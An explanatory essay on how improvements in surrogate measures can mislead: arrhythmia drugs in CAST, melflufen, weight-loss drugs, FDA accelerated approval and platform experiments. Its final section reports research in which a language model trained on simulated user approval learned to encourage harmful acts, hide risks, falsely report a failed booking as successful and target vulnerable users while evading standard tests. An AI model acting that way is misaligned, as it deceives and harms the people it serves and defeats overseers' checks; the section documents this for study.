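Weight-loss drugs create the same opportunity, because Diabetes on the Net reports that some people who stop taking them start again later. A clinic that measured weight loss from the start of each prescription would count every restart as a new patient. If one person lost 15 kg, regained it and lost it again, the clinic would record 30 kg of weight loss.

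## How can a drug improve a test result and still harm patients?

Most drugs act on the body in more than one way, and a test result reflects only some of those actions. If a drug helps through the process that the test measures but does more harm through another, patients' results improve while their health gets worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox* when the test result is a surrogate endpoint whose improvement normally goes with better health. The best-known example comes from a trial of heart drugs in which every patient had responded well to a drug before the main comparison began.

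### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppress the beats, hoping to prevent deaths. Doctors could use a portable heart monitor to check whether the beats had become rarer, but nobody knew whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

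Researchers designed the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to Veeva, which republishes the trial's registry record, 27 centers began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that their average age was 61 and 18% were women. Each had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier.

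In an opening phase, doctors tried to suppress each patient's extra heartbeats with encainide, flecainide or moricizine. By the end of March 1989 they had succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, according to the trial's first publication, *Preliminary report* (1989). Only those 1,727 entered the main comparison, where researchers randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. All of them were early successes, who would have had reason to answer yes if the diet app from the earlier examples had asked "Did it work?" at the end of the opening phase.

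The table covers patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. There were 1,455 by the time of the 1989 report and slightly more in the final analysis. The average follow-up was ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
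| Deaths, final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |

In the 1989 report, patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped both drugs that April. The final totals in NEJM Journal Watch amount to one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, increased most.

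Doctors had no warning from milder problems, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups. A cardiologist with 50 such patients on the drugs would have seen about four deaths in ten months, when one or two would have been normal. The liquid-protein deaths attracted attention because the dieters were young and had healthy arteries, but a sudden death in a 61-year-old heart patient seems unremarkable, so the excess became visible only because the trial had a placebo group.

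*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) puts the number of lives lost to this mistake in the thousands. The true number depends on how many patients took the drugs outside the trial. At the trial's rate, treating about 22,000 similar patients for ten months would cause 1,000 extra deaths.

The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second stage, CAST-II, but changed the opening phase so that some patients took a placebo from the start. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this stage early too, because too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug. The original design could easily have missed such deaths because it randomized only patients whose early treatment had succeeded. Patients who died in the opening phase were never randomized,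 and since everyone took a drug during that phase, there was no placebo group for comparison.

### Effects through the surrogate and around it

A simple equation describes what happened:

*total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes*

In the 1989 report, the drugs added about 4.6 deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing extra beats by itself prevented one death per 100, the drugs must have caused about 5.6 deaths per 100 in other ways. If suppression prevented no deaths, the drugs caused about 4.6 per 100 in other ways. CAST can't separate these effects, because the researchers couldn't suppress the beats without giving a drug. A heart monitor can't separate them either, because it records only the beats, not the drug's other effects.

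The trial's researchers could not establish how the drugs killed patients. A common explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which makes dangerous rhythms more likely when part of the heart muscle is short of blood.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes three ways a treatment can affect survival: entirely through the surrogate, partly through it, or separately from its effect on the surrogate. In the first case, the surrogate is a reliable guide to survival. In the other two, the treatment's other effects can be harmful enough to shorten survival even when the surrogate improves.

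In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate endpoint. Once a patient's surrogate value is known, the patient's treatment should provide no further information about the outcome:

*P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)*

Here *P* is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". In CAST, this would require patients with the same number of extra beats to have the same risk of death on a drug as on placebo. If that had been true, and if fewer extra beats went with a lower risk, the drug groups would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group, but they had more than twice as many.

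Prentice's criterion is stricter than necessary for avoiding harm, since it also excludes a drug that has extra benefits the surrogate doesn't capture. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three looser conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. In each group, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values for the better, which is more than improving the average.
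3. At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

To see why these conditions are enough, imagine giving the untreated group the treated group's surrogate values. Those values are better, and better values go with better outcomes, so the group's outcomes can't get worse. Now add the treatment's other effects. Treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value, so again outcomes can't get worse. The imagined group now matches the treated group, so the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated group did.

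A treatment can break one of these conditions and still be beneficial, so a failed check doesn't prove that a surrogate is useless. A passed check has a more serious limitation, because researchers can only check the conditions in a trial that measured the real outcome, where they already know whether the treatment helped. They want to know whether the surrogate will be reliable in the next trial, where nobody measures that outcome.

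### Three routes to the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). They showed that a treatment can harm patients even when it improves a surrogate, improving that surrogate benefits patients, and the surrogate meets several of the standard criteria. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

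One question is whether the treatment might harm patients directly, by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The CAST drugs probably did this.

A surrogate and an outcome may go together only because something else affects both, which is called confounding. For example, extra heartbeats may partly be a sign of scarred heart muscle. If the scar causes both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats won't reduce the risk of death. Confounding can also make a harmful change look protective. If a high level of some blood protein added one percentage point to everyone's risk of death, but fit people were more likely to have a high level, people with high levels could still die less often overall.

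| | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fit people | 800 people, 2% die | 200 people, 1% die |
| 1,000 frail people | 200 people, 11% die | 800 people, 10% die |
| Everyone | 38 of 1,000 die | 82 of 1,000 die |

A drug that raised the level in all 2,000 people and did nothing else would increase deaths from 120 to 130. Raising the level still looks like a good idea, because people with a high level die at less than half the rate of people with a low one.

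Comparing patients with the same level would also mislead an analyst about the cause. In a trial of this drug, all treated patients would have a high level and 6.5% of them would die, compared with 3.8% of untreated patients with a high level. The drug fails Prentice's criterion, and the analyst might blame a side effect, although the drug acts only through the protein. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, comparing people who happen to share a surrogate value is different from setting that value by experiment. Here, patients with a naturally high level are mostly fit, whereas those who got it from the drug are mostly frail.

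A drug can also improve the average surrogate and still harm patients if the people whose surrogate improves are not the people whose health depends on it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mm Hg in 80 patients whose arteries are strong enough that the change doesn't affect their risk of stroke, and raises it by 10 mm Hg in 20 patients with fragile arteries, for whom lower pressure would help prevent strokes. Average pressure falls by 6 mm Hg, but the risk of stroke rises in the 20 patients and stays the same in the other 80.

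A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome rules out none of this. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct a case in which a treatment raises everyone's surrogate by 1 and lowers everyone's outcome by 1. Half the people also have some trait, such as good general fitness, that raises both measures by an amount *α*. With a certain amount of random noise, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is:

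*correlation = (α² − 1) ÷ (α² + 5)*

With *α* = 10, the correlation between the two measures is 0.94. It is high because fit people score well on both, and it barely reflects what the treatment does. A system that chose treatments by their effect on the surrogate would treat everyone, and every treatment would do harm.

Even when a treatment helps everyone, relying on a surrogate can also lead to poor choices if there isn't enough treatment for everyone. In another example adapted from Xu and colleagues, half the population would gain 3 points on the surrogate and 3 in health, while the other half would gain 5 on the surrogate but only 1 in health. A clinic that can treat half the population and chooses patients by their expected surrogate gain would treat the group that gains 1 point in health. Choosing patients at random would give an average health gain of 2 points among those treated.

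### Current methods for guarding against it

Surrogates often correctly predict whether a drug will help patients. Hsiao and Parast cite the leukemia drug imatinib, which US regulators first approved because of its effects on patients' blood counts and cancer cells. Longer studies showed that it extended survival. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes a similar success with Jardiance, a diabetes drug approved for lowering blood sugar that turned out to reduce cardiovascular deaths. Refusing to use surrogates would have delayed both drugs. Statisticians have therefore tried to estimate how likely a surrogate is to mislead in a particular new trial.

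Hsiao and colleagues start from one earlier trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They ask how much the relationship between the two would have to change in the new trial before a harmful effect became plausible. If a small change is enough, the surrogate is a weak basis for a decision. However, it is hard to know how much change to expect.

Hsiao and Parast use data from several earlier trials to estimate the probability that a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients. They fit curves relating the surrogate to the outcome for treated and untreated patients, and measure how much these curves vary between trials. They then generate hundreds of plausible curves for the new trial, combine each with the surrogate values recorded there, and calculate the share of results in which the treatment is harmful. The method assumes that the new trial's curves vary in the same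 way as the earlier ones. A drug with a new kind of side effect could break that assumption, and researchers couldn't detect this from the surrogate data.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that a trial shows how each patient does with the treatment or without it, but never both. Nobody can therefore observe whether the patients whose surrogate improved most are also the ones whose health improved most. The researchers consider a wide range of possible links between the two that fit the trial data, and choose the weight for the surrogate that performs best under the least favorable link. If the data leave open the possibility that treatment improves the surrogate while harming patients, the weight shrinks toward zero, the point at which the surrogate is ignored.

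The researchers tested the method on a trial of a very-low-protein diet in 255 people with advanced kidney disease. They used the change in the kidneys' filtration rate after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. The measured benefit at two years was about 1.7 units. Each row shows the prediction when the researchers learned the surrogate's weight from a different earlier trial.

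| Earlier trial | Patients | Prediction, worst-case method | Prediction, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A (low-protein diet) | 584 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DAPA-CKD (dapagliflozin) | 4,041 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ALTITUDE (aliskiren) | 8,150 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

The worst-case method gave almost no weight to ALTITUDE, the largest source of data, because that trial's data did not reliably support the surrogate. The standard method predicted more than twice the actual benefit. For DAPA-CKD, the worst-case method's prediction was slightly less accurate than the standard method's. All the predictions were imprecise, and the test was fairly easy because the surrogate and the outcome were the same measurement taken six months apart.

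The method checks whether individual patients' gains on the surrogate tend to go with gains in health. Liu and colleagues note that passing this check does not by itself exclude the ordinary surrogate paradox, in which a treatment's average effects on the surrogate and on health have opposite signs. Ruling out the paradox requires further conditions, which researchers can check only if they have data on the health outcome itself.

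### Melphalan flufenamide

CAST's result was unusually clear. In contrast, regulators in the United States and Europe reviewed the same trial of the cancer drug melphalan flufenamide (melflufen) and reached different decisions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved melphalan flufenamide in February 2021 for people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had few treatment options left. It based the approval on the share of 97 patients whose cancer shrank, all of whom took the drug, and required the company, Oncopeptides, to run a further trial. In that trial, OCEAN, researchers randomly assigned 495 patients to melphalan flufenamide or an established drug, pomalidomide. Both groups also took the steroid dexamethasone. The main measure was *progression-free survival*, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, which researchers often use as a surrogate for how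 long patients live.

OncLive reports a median progression-free survival of 6.8 months on melphalan flufenamide and 4.9 on pomalidomide. Median overall survival was shorter on melphalan flufenamide, at 19.8 months versus 25.0. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.44), so the data are compatible with a death rate between 15% lower and 44% higher on melphalan flufenamide.

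Even the gain in progression-free survival is in dispute. According to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), the analysis the company had agreed to in advance found no improvement. The 1.9-month gain appeared only after the company reassessed 29 pomalidomide patients whose progression had not been confirmed. If the FDA is right, progression-free survival did not improve in OCEAN, so it does not conflict with the overall survival result. The drug may be an example of the surrogate paradox if the reanalysis is right, but the difference in overall survival could still be due to chance.

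The other dispute is about which patients the drug harmed. *Exceptional long-term responses from OCEAN and HORIZON trials* gives results for two subgroups of patients, divided by whether their cancer had returned within three years of a transplant of their own stem cells.

| Patients | Median survival, melphalan flufenamide | Median survival, pomalidomide | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
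| No transplant, or cancer returned after more than three years | 23.6 months | 19.8 months | 0.83 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Cancer returned within three years of transplant | 15.7 months | 28.7 months | 1.8 (*p* = 0.03) |

The split has a plausible biological explanation. Transplant patients usually receive a high dose of melphalan, a close chemical relative of the new drug, so an early relapse may mean that the cancer resists both. But the company divided the patients this way after seeing the results. An FDA advisory committee said that such analyses should be used only to generate hypotheses for a new trial, and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks for the patients it was approved for. The FDA finalized its withdrawal of approval in February 2024.

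European regulators had accepted the split and approved the drug in 2022, but only for patients without a transplant or with a late relapse. The EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, cites these patients' longer progression-free survival (9.3 months against 4.6) and longer overall survival. But their advantage in overall survival could easily be due to chance. The evidence that some patients should avoid the drug is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helps others live longer.

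Garibotto, Soncini and colleagues (2026), in *Melflufen in Multiple Myeloma*, suggest several reasons why progression and survival might have diverged. The drug suppresses the production of blood cells, and the accumulated damage may have caused complications or interfered with treatment. The harm would then have come from an effect other than the one the drug was meant to have, as in CAST. Patients in the two groups may also have received different treatments after their cancer progressed, in which case the drug would be less to blame. The reviewers still consider the survival result a safety concern that cannot be dismissed as a flaw in the trial's methods.

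### Weight as a surrogate endpoint

When people lose weight to prevent heart attacks and strokes, weight is a surrogate endpoint too. Two large placebo-controlled trials tested appetite-reducing drugs in people at high risk of both. SCOUT, published in 2010, tested sibutramine, and SELECT, published in 2023, tested semaglutide.

| | Sibutramine (SCOUT) | Semaglutide (SELECT) |
|---|---|---|
| People randomized | 9,804 | 17,604 |
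| Who they were | 55 or older, with excess weight and heart disease, diabetes or both | 45 or older, with excess weight and heart disease but no diabetes |
| Weight compared with placebo | About 2.4 kg lower after one year | About 8.5% of body weight lower after two years |
| Major cardiovascular events, drug against placebo | 11.4% against 10.0% | 6.5% against 8.0% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.16 (1.03–1.31) | 0.80 (0.72–0.90) |

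Sibutramine and semaglutide both reduced weight. Over about three and a half years, sibutramine caused roughly one extra cardiovascular event for every 70 people, mostly nonfatal heart attacks and strokes, but did not increase deaths. Semaglutide prevented about one event for every 67 people over a similar period. Like CAST, SCOUT had an opening phase, in which everyone took sibutramine for six weeks before randomization, so the people compared had already tolerated the drug.

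The drugs' other effects partly explain the difference. Sibutramine reduces appetite by prolonging the action of the chemical messengers serotonin and noradrenaline, and noradrenaline can also raise pulse and blood pressure. In SCOUT, blood pressure fell in both groups, but slightly less in the sibutramine group. If the weight loss alone prevented 0.3 events per 100 people, the drug must have caused 1.7 in other ways to produce the net increase of 1.4.

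Semaglutide's other effects seem mostly helpful, since it lowers blood pressure, blood sugar and markers of inflammation. A 2025 analysis of SELECT estimated that reductions in waist size accounted for about a third of the cardiovascular benefit. Semaglutide also produced much more weight loss than sibutramine, so its benefit from weight loss was probably larger too. But semaglutide raises the pulse by a few beats a minute, so adding pulse to the outcome signal would not have been enough to tell the helpful drug from the harmful one.

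In the Look AHEAD diabetes trial, the intensive diet and exercise group lost more weight than the control group but had about the same rate of heart attacks and strokes. Across the three trials, weight loss came with more cardiovascular events in one, fewer in another, and no clear change in Look AHEAD.

An app that ranked treatments by weight loss would place semaglutide above sibutramine, which is correct for these outcomes, but it would also wrongly place sibutramine above a placebo.

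## How often does early success point the wrong way?

The heart drugs in CAST and the weight-loss drug sibutramine are famous because they failed, so they can't show how common such failures are. To estimate a rate, researchers need a large set of treatments chosen for their early results before anyone knew how they would turn out. The US accelerated approval program has produced such a set since 1992.

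Later trials of these drugs can confirm that patients live longer or feel better, fail to show such a benefit, or show harm. A trial may fail to show a benefit because any difference was too small to distinguish from chance or because the researchers measured something else. A drug without a proven benefit may still help a little, so a long list of such drugs isn't evidence that early success usually leads to harm.

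### How accelerated approval works

The FDA's accelerated approval program began as a response to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trial requirements delayed new treatments for dying patients, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a legal phrase quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the approval if it fails.

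Each approval covers one *indication*, a specific use such as treating a certain stage of lung cancer, so the same drug can succeed in one and fail in another. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by at least a set amount.

### The record for cancer drugs

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 confirmatory trials. In 34 of them (33%), patients on the drug lived longer. Only 35 of the trials reported quality of life, and it improved in 14 of those (40%).

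All 102 trials come from the program's successes, the cancer indications that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval. The FDA granted accelerated approval to 166 cancer indications between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, it had converted 102 of them, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still waiting. If none of the 30 withdrawn indications lengthened survival, adding them to the total lowers the share with a survival benefit to 34 of 132, or 26%.

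Two other studies selected drugs differently. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) included withdrawn and undecided indications. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) included both regular and accelerated approvals, and counted a survival benefit if any randomized trial found one.

| Study | Cancer indications | Longer survival confirmed | Longer survival not shown | Harm shown |
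|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 converted to regular approval | 34 (33%) | 68 | Not counted |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 given accelerated approval, 2012–2020 | 27 (30%) | 30 tested, 33 unknown | Not counted |
| Elbaz and colleagues | 147 approved on a surrogate, 2006–2023, and later tested for survival | 38 (26%) | 109 | Not counted |

The studies cover many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also probably miss some real benefits, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer worsens, which shrinks any difference in survival.

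The FDA can convert an approval without evidence of longer survival, because it sometimes accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Of the 51 converted indications in Naci and colleagues' sample, 26 had only surrogate evidence.

None of the three studies counted how many drugs shortened lives. The closest estimate comes from Naci and colleagues, who built a model from trial results and Medicare records of drug use. They estimated that early access shortened survival in 4 of the 90 indications, made no difference in 41, lengthened it by up to half a year per patient in 35, and lengthened it by more than that in 10. The four losses may be due to chance, since the model used survival differences even when they were not statistically significant. The model could also have missed losses, because it assumed no effect wherever survival data were lacking. A few percent is therefore a rough guess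 at how often these drugs shortened survival.

Early access gave about 179,000 Medicare patients an estimated 76,000 more years of life, an average of roughly five months each. But three drug indications, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Spending per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

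### How many approvals end in withdrawal?

The FDA publishes tables of cancer indications grouped by outcome. In versions from April to August 2026, there were 125 indications under *Verified Clinical Benefit*, 56 under *Ongoing*, and 31 under *Withdrawn*. Of the 156 with a final outcome, 20% had been withdrawn. Twenty-five of the 31 withdrawals date from 2020 to 2024, after the FDA began reviewing old approvals more actively.

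A withdrawn approval usually means that nobody confirmed a benefit. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's progression. Four later trials did not confirm a benefit, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival gain to deaths caused by the treatment. A finding of no benefit can therefore include harms that offset a drug's benefits.

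Harm was clearer with tazemetostat (Tazverik), which the FDA approved in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and a type of lymphoma. In a later lymphoma trial, 18 of 318 patients on the drug (5.7%) developed new blood cancers, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Alerts on Increased Blood Cancer Risk with Tazverik*. Ryan (2026) reports that none did on placebo. The known rate at approval was 1.7%. The company announced a voluntary withdrawal in 2026, after the table was compiled, so the table's count of 31 does not include it.

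The tables also show that nivolumab (Opdivo) has verified benefits in melanoma but lost its approval for small-cell lung cancer. A good early result in one group of patients may therefore be a poor guide for another.

### Drugs outside cancer

The record outside cancer is smaller. The FDA's *Withdrawn* table for blood, neurological and other disorders lists seven indications, but no study comparable to the cancer ones shows how many of the remaining drugs helped patients live longer or feel better.

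Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe several of the failures. Voxelotor (Oxbryta) received accelerated approval for sickle cell disease in 2019. The surrogate was the level of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Later data linked the drug to a greater risk of death and to more vaso-occlusive crises, which cause severe pain and organ damage. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024. Voxelotor is a clear example of harm, but the FDA's table does not include it.

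The results for Alzheimer's drugs mostly fall in the "not shown" category. In large trials, researchers have tested eight antibodies against amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The drugs cleared plaque well, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline. One of the eight, aducanumab (Aduhelm), reached patients through accelerated approval and left the market in 2024.

The evidence on obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a drug for a chronic liver disease, was mixed. Confirmatory trials found no reduction in deaths or liver transplants, though a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials found one. Some patients on the drug suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA left it on the market while it considered more data, then requested its withdrawal in 2025.

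### The case for using surrogates

Waiting for better evidence also has a cost. Accelerated approval makes drugs available about three years earlier, and a patient with advanced cancer may not live that long. A standard formula shows why survival trials take time:

*deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²*

Elbaz and colleagues found a median hazard ratio of 0.71 among cancer drugs approved because they lengthened survival, meaning a death rate 29% lower than in the control group. A trial with two equal groups needs about 270 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The initial trials in Tibau and colleagues' sample had a median of only 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 had no control group. Advanced tumors rarely shrink without treatment, so if a third of them shrink in a trial with no control group, the drug is probably responsible.

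Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is a good example of a surrogate that worked. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to antiretroviral drugs, which lower viral load and so act directly on the cause of the disease. The FDA now accepts an undetectable viral load as grounds for regular approval, with no confirmatory trial. It also grants regular approval for lowering blood pressure or LDL cholesterol.

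Surrogates have been useful in cancer too. Pembrolizumab (Keytruda) received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and regular approval a year later, and it substantially improved ten-year survival.

### Evidence from technology companies

Technology companies test far more changes than drug companies do. A large platform may run over 10,000 experiments a year, each showing a new design or ranking method to a random group of users. Most experiments last only a few weeks, though the companies care about how the changes perform months later.

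*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought early gains rarely become later losses, or the reverse. They also thought published work overstates how often this happens, because reversals make interesting papers. In one analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

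The size of an effect changed more often than its direction. A Pinterest feature that displayed badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and a year.

Early results were more likely to reverse when a change affected the quality of what users saw. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Someone who judged both experiments by their early results would have chosen more clickbait and more notifications.

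The workshop is good evidence of what experienced practitioners believe, but much weaker evidence about health advice. Participants acknowledged that systematic public data on long-run effects are scarce. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects, good or bad, so long experiments leave out many changes with extreme effects.

The companies also often measure the same thing early and late, such as activity in the first week and activity six months later. Body weight behaves somewhat similarly, since early leads in the diet trials shrank more often than they reversed. But a diet's early success is weight loss, while its harms include gallstones and fatal heart rhythms, which body weight doesn't measure. Tracking activity on a platform for longer wouldn't reveal that kind of harm either, and users can become more active without being better off.

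### Why an optimizer can do worse than the average

Even if reversals are rare, a system that searches for the highest early score may find them often. Suppose one in 20 diet plans is harmful in the long run. Early scores for the harmful plans and for the other plans each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the harmful plans average 1.5 points higher.

| Plans compared | Chance that the plan with the best early score is harmful |
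|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 82% |

A researcher who followed up on a random sample of plans would correctly report that 95% are harmless, but an app that recommended the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would usually recommend a harmful one.

As with the best-of-*n* formula, the result depends on how early scores relate to later harm. If harmful plans had worse early scores, searching for the best early score would make the chosen plan safer.

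Evidence from cancer drugs gives some support to the safer case. Experts interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues considered a large effect on the surrogate a good sign, and drugs that shortened survival usually either had small effects on tumors or were seriously toxic. But companies have traditionally developed cancer drugs at the highest dose patients can tolerate, and with newer targeted drugs, a higher dose adds toxicity without necessarily working better. A search for the dose that shrinks tumors most would not account for toxicity, so it could select a dose at the toxic end of the range.

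Optimizing for an early result can also break its link to later results (causal Goodhart). One participant in the technology workshop gave the example of a company that notices people who use its product on day 7 tend to still use it on day 60. If the company sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will open the product on day 7, but they may not be any more likely to keep using it.

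Published rates also come from options people had already screened. Drug companies discard most candidates before a large trial, and engineers rarely test a change they expect to drive users away. A program that generates its own diet plans may try some that no dietitian would propose, and the record of approved drugs is little help in predicting how those plans would turn out.

### What drug regulation has and a feedback loop lacks

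Drug regulators can correct a mistaken early judgment because they usually have a control group, a required later trial, and the power to withdraw approval. The diet app from the earlier examples has none of these.

Many cancer drugs are approved based on trials without a control group, but the confirmatory trial usually has one. In Tazverik's confirmatory trial, 18 people taking the drug developed new blood cancers and nobody in the placebo group did, which made the cases hard to dismiss. A health app without a comparison group would have had only scattered reports of new cancers in people who already had cancer.

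Confirmatory trials can be very late. The FDA approved pralatrexate (Folotyn) for a rare lymphoma in 2009, and its confirmatory trial will not finish until 2030. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to gain regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approving a drug, and companies must report progress every 180 days. The app's developer does not have to find out what happened to users after week eight.

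The same law sped up withdrawals. The FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, over its maker's objections. Under the new rules, it withdrew melphalan flufenamide seven months after proposing to. An app could drop a diet plan within minutes, but only if its users' early answers got worse or someone with other evidence had the authority to overrule the ranking.

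## Do AI systems trained on feedback learn to give harmful advice?

Language models learn to give harmful advice when researchers train them on feedback from simulated users who approve of it. Training on feedback from real users has had milder effects, mostly making models more flattering and less helpful. Chatbots have also given people dangerous diet advice, but no documented case shows that the chatbot learned it from its users' weight loss.

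### Training on simulated approval

The clearest early demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, as a person might with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model to make highly rated answers more likely, then repeated the process with more simulated users. The diet app learns in the same kind of loop.

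| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool returned an error | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
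| Politics | An answer to a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from some poor answers in the advice setting. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so a rating could reflect how a user felt about trying a cigarette but not the effects of smoking for years. Williams and colleagues give this short-sightedness as one reason that feedback from real users could also mislead a model.

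In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users were independent and rated sound advice higher, but as few as 2% were gullible or overdependent and rated encouragement higher. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

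A hypothetical example shows why training favors this. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users approve of encouragement but only 10% of other users do, while 30% of vulnerable users and 80% of other users approve of sound advice.

| Strategy | Average approval if 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users, sound advice for the rest | 80.2% |

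Targeting raises the average by 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement and have no reason to investigate. To target vulnerable users, the model needs some clue about who they are. In the experiment, the clues were in the users' background descriptions, and the effect persisted even when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible. A real chatbot could pick up similar clues from what users say about themselves.

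Standard tests of *sycophancy* (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxic language mostly missed the problem, as scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

The researchers also tried discarding conversations that a separate model judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking. When the researchers had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

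All of these users were simulated, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action went on to have a good experience. The experiments show that training can teach a model to identify and exploit users who reward harmful advice, but they don't measure how common such users are.

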